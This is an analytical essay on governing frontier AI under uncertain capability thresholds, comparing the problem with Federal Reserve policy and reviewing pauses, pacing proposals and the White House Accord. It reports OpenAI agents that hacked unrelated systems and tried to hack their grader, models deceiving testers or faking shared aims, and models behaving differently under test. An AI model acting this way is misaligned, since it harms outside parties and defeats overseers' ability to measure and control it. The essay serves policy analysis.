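Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study this case. Crossing an unknown threshold sets off a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe. They call the probability that it is already under way the "legacy of the past". For a single past step, it is:

F × e^(−t/m) ÷ (1 − F + F × e^(−t/m))

F is the original probability that the step crossed the threshold, t is the time since then, and m is the average delay. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having crossed a threshold, and the resulting harm takes a year on average to appear. After six months without harm, the probability that the model crossed the threshold is still 6.3 per cent. If harm followed at once, that probability would already be zero.

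Now suppose the company releases a more capable model every six months, and each release adds a 10 per cent chance of crossing a threshold that earlier models had not reached. The legacy falls during the months without warning signs after each release, then rises again with the next one. Over successive releases, its level just after a release climbs towards about 25 per cent, even though no warning sign has appeared.

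The calculation also needs a record of when models reached each level. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) explain why a precautionary principle might be useful when decision-makers can't always see what happened before them. Regulators who don't know about a company's unreleased models are in a similar position.

The planner's best action depends on whether retreating reduces the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and can turn back before it breaks. A fall does less harm nearer the shore. In their pandemic example, a planner who cares most about saving lives imposes a strict lockdown in case the health system is already heading for collapse. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is larger. If no collapse comes, the planner becomes more confident that the earlier level of infection was safe and slowly returns to it.

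If retreating would achieve little, the planner instead pushes further than it would with no legacy, because the catastrophe may come anyway and the benefits are available only until then. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

Retreat can work when the danger depends on access to the company's service. The developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the model, which cuts off help to an attacker halfway through a project. Retreat does much less once someone has copied the weights. The theory would then seem to favour fatalism. Anthropic's 2024 exception for competitors was based on similar reasoning, that its own models would add little risk if a rival's were already dangerous.

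But the fatalistic result assumes one catastrophe and a single planner who weighs all the benefits and harms. AI developers face several thresholds. Even if a model that can help with a known biological weapon has already been stolen, building one that can design a new weapon or speed up AI research can still cause harm. Having crossed one threshold is therefore a poor reason to approach the next one faster.

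Uncertain detection can also justify changing course more than once. Tankov (2025) models a climate threshold whose crossing people can detect only through noisy measurements. They are reluctant to cut emissions before the crossing and keen to avoid the damage after it. The best policy alternates between strict and weak periods as they come to think a crossing more or less likely. AI developers can tighten and loosen filters in this way, as when Anthropic reportedly loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions after two months. Alternating is harder with security for model weights, because someone who steals them during a weak period keeps a permanent copy.

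## What the cases share, where AI differs from monetary policy, and the alternatives to waiting

In each of these seven cases, officials or developers could not observe what they needed to know, so they relied on an indirect measure.

| Case | What nobody could observe | Measure used | Delay | Size of the error | Direction of the mistake | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1970s | Natural rate of unemployment | Official output gap | 11 years, from the 1965 dispute to the 1977 revision | 2 points of unemployment; over 10 points of output in 1975 | Danger seemed further away than it was | Inflation of up to 14.8 per cent, then unemployment of 10.8 per cent |
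| US, 1996 to 2000 | Natural rate of unemployment | Fed staff estimates | Up to 16 months before staff began to allow for faster productivity growth | Roughly 1 to 2 points | Danger seemed closer than it was | Little, because the Fed waited; up to 4.2 million jobs if it had not |
| US, 2020 to 2022 | Maximum employment | Unemployment and the share of people in work | About two years, from inflation passing its target to a substantial effect | Full employment recognised ten months late, judging by vacancies | Danger seemed further away than it was | Over four years of inflation above target, only partly avoidable |
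| US money target, 1982 | How loose or tight policy was | M1 growth | Fed set the target aside within the year | Velocity growth 8 points below its trend | Policy looked too loose when it was tight | A deeper recession, if the Fed had kept to the target |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Whether it could help someone make a weapon | Planning trial and quicker tests | Almost none, because safeguards were ready | Measured ratio 2.53; true value perhaps 1.3 to 6.3 | Unknown, possibly a false alarm | Extra computing and refused requests |
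| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Its ability on very long tasks | METR's time horizon | About two months from test to publication | Measured at 16 hours or more; interval 8.5 to 55 | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic's research speed, 2026 | The pace of progress without AI | Capabilities index | 113 days to the outside review | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times | Unknown | Unknown |

Little of the delay in the monetary cases came from collecting data. In 2021 the Federal Reserve had timely price data but spent most of a year deciding what it meant, and in the 1970s officials needed years of high inflation before they agreed that their estimate was badly wrong. Faster tests may therefore help an AI developer less than deciding in advance which results would change its mind.

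Where waiting or precaution did little harm, someone had usually acted early. Greenspan could safely wait in 1996 because the Federal Reserve had raised its rate by 3 percentage points in 1994 and 1995. Anthropic could respond to ambiguous test results in 2025 because it had already built its filters. In 2021, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's rate was near zero, and it would have to rise a long way before it stopped stimulating the economy.

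Economists eventually worked out roughly how wrong the Federal Reserve had been, and officials changed their strategy in response. Officials sometimes overcorrected, as when the strategy they adopted in 2020 to avoid raising rates too early led them to raise rates too late. AI developers have less to learn from, because nobody has established whether Opus 4 was dangerous without its safeguards, or whether the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled by July 2026.

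### Where the comparison breaks down

A mistake at one Federal Reserve meeting usually changes inflation by a fraction of a percentage point, and many such mistakes in a row produced the inflation of the 1970s. AI developers have made only a few decisions about thresholds, and nobody has yet used a model to cause the kind of catastrophe the weapons thresholds describe, so nobody can count how often the tests miss a real danger.

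Central banks also risk smaller losses than AI developers do. Volcker's recession was painful, but the economy recovered within a few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears something worse from AI, partly because of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar goals could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

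Even that would be less than the cost of a deep recession, since losing 5 per cent of US output for a year would cost over a trillion dollars. But the comparison with monetary policy then fails, because Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve. A central bank can lower inflation after a mistake, but nobody can revive the victims of a biological weapon or recover every copy of a stolen model.

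When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, no rival issuer of dollars can undo the effect by lending more cheaply. An AI developer that stops scaling, however, may only change which company reaches the danger first. To address this, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers agree to pause related work whenever any member's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The plan still relies on the tests, and on each company admitting a failure that would trigger a pause for the whole group.

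Models can also interfere with their own measurement. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system grading them. Monetary policy has a milder version of this problem, because people change their behaviour when a central bank sets a target, as British banks did under the corset. But the government could check the money figures against unemployment and the value of the pound. A developer has fewer independent checks if a model recognises several kinds of test and behaves differently in all of them.

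### What developers can do that central banks can't

A developer can run thousands of tests on a model before any customer uses it, strengthen the safeguards and test it again, whereas a central bank can't try out 4 per cent unemployment on a copy of the economy. The developer also decides how large its next training run will be and can stop it at any time. The Federal Reserve can only change the cost of borrowing and then wait a year or more while millions of households and firms respond.

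These advantages help most with dangers that begin when a model is released. They help less when a model can do harm during development, as in the Hugging Face incident, where the test itself led to the attack. In such cases, a developer needs some safeguards before it can safely find out whether it needs more.

Developers may also be able to withdraw a model after releasing it, and events in June 2026 gave some evidence of how well this works. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *Trump administration lifts Claude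 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can therefore switch it off far faster than a central bank can change inflation. But switching off a model doesn't erase the advice it has already given or the programs it has written, and a developer can't switch off a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic had announced these two models only that month, so few customers can have come to depend on them. A company would find it harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year. And the government gave the order, so we can't learn from this episode whether a company would choose to withdraw its best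 product when the evidence was unclear.

### Keeping the commitments and improving the tests

Karnofsky would keep testing for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to the results, although he no longer wants a company to promise to pause alone. The best argument for this is that slowing down is more useful when there is something to study. Amodei now wants to slow down, but he agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

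Defenders also argue that testing has changed what companies do, while campaigns for an immediate pause have not stopped any company. Companies built filters because their policies said they would need them, and California now requires large developers to publish such policies. Defenders would respond to weak tests by funding better ones, such as larger trials with people, and by requiring safeguards whenever the results are unclear. Anthropic added safeguards after unclear results in 2025, and the harm from a possible false alarm was small. But better tests depend on testers keeping up with the models, which METR and Anthropic have both struggled to do.

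Some critics reply that nobody has worked out how to write a test of dangerous ability into law. They prefer measures that need no threshold, such as making developers liable for harm, licensing them, or restricting new data centres. These would slow development at once, whatever the test results. Supporters of conditional commitments answer that measures openly meant to slow AI have made even less political progress.

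### Have companies already ignored the warning signs?

Some people argue that AI developers have already passed warning signs that would once have stopped them. A company writing a conditional commitment in 2020 might well have promised to pause if its models deceived people or pretended to share its aims. Models have since done these things in experiments, or come close, and development has continued. The critics think companies should act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed. They think a company should respond when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it strictly meets the promise's conditions.

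The main rebuttal is that people in 2020 were guessing which behaviour would come with real danger. Their list of warning signs would have been no more reliable than an early estimate of the natural rate of unemployment. In the late 1990s unemployment fell below nearly every estimate of that rate, and underlying inflation hardly moved. Similarly, a model can deceive its testers and still be too weak to do much harm. Companies that stopped at the first such sign would also have lost the chance to study it in more capable models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

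This shows that passing an old warning sign need not have been a mistake, but not that companies would respond to a better one. Officials in the 2010s had good reason to keep lowering their estimates of the natural rate as unemployment fell, because they could see that inflation was still low. A developer has no such check, because a model may be able to help make a weapon long before anyone uses it to do so. When a company drops a threshold that its models have reached, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or changed its mind because stopping would be expensive.

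A more recent case doesn't depend on hindsight about 2020. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff raised concerns in time and their managers did not act on them, which better tests would not have fixed.

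### Slowing down before an alarm

Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing the frontier", would take effect before a model reaches a danger point. In September 2026, he gave two reasons for the change. The first was the Hugging Face incident, and the second was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time to work on alignment.

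Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

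Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work. He also proposed that US law require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei suggested to Congress a 60-to-90-day wait, which he calls a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Officials would only have to judge whether a new model was much better than the last one, whereas a threshold requires them to judge how close it is to a catastrophe. The wait resembles the interest rate rule based on changes, which worked well when nobody knew the natural rate. Slower growth would also reduce the safety margin a developer needs.

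But a wait of this length would slow progress only modestly. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of such a wait if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the leading developers kept to it throughout. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

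Under the same model, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the postponement and use them when training starts, as they could under a limit on pretraining loss.

Critics object to Amodei's role as well as his numbers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the public should let the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both welcomed Amodei's first essay. They might be convinced of the danger, or the plan might require little of them. In the second essay, Amodei answers part of this objection by calling for a law. He also says that complying with that law should not protect companies from lawsuits,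 and that states should be free to go further.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about lawsuits and state laws but disputes Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei wants the company to lead so that others copy its safety practices, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the faster race.

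### Pausing now

Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people. The United States' lead over China is too small to give it that much time without an agreement. An immediate pause would gain some time and show China that the United States was serious. There is some public pressure for such a deal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI.

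This position is also conditional. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence whatever happened, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Unlike with a conditional scaling commitment, though, companies would stop first and resume only once they knew with high confidence how to build such systems safely, or the talks had failed.

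The AI Futures Project is also sceptical of blocking models that reach a capability threshold unless their safety improves. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without judging how dangerous a model is. The cap would also slow the search for better algorithms. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Amodei hopes a clear procedure would prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so weak.

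Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. That promise is conditional too, but he specifies no test for deciding when to stop.

### The case against early restraint

Those two worries are also the main reasons for not slowing down at all. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a very large number of people would die because of a year's delay. They would be hard to identify, like the workers who would have lost jobs if the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in 1996.

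As a rough calculation, suppose the world would lose 50 years' worth of AI's benefits in a catastrophe and one year's worth from a delay. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 50, or 2 percentage points. Counting the people killed would lower that threshold. Someone who expects any damage from AI to be small and temporary would need a much larger reduction in risk to justify the same delay.

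A delay can also raise the risk if a less careful developer takes the lead. This objection applies most strongly to a long slowdown by one company or country. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Their argument supports a slowdown shorter than the American lead. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary, while Amodei treats such an agreement as one of three steps.

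The US government has put more weight on benefits and competition. Basu reports that on the day in September when President Trump brought the companies together to sign a safety agreement, he also promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

### What the White House Accord requires

That agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of protection:

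- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

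The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The document says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", but it sets no penalty for ignoring them. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

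None of the four layers sets a capability threshold, a limit on the pace of development or a point at which a company must stop. The outside auditors would do some of the independent checking that Amodei wants from embedded evaluators. But he also wants evaluators to judge whether a company's controls are adequate, while the Accord only requires auditors to establish whether the controls work as intended. A company with weak controls could therefore pass its audit, unless the standards due in January set a minimum strength.
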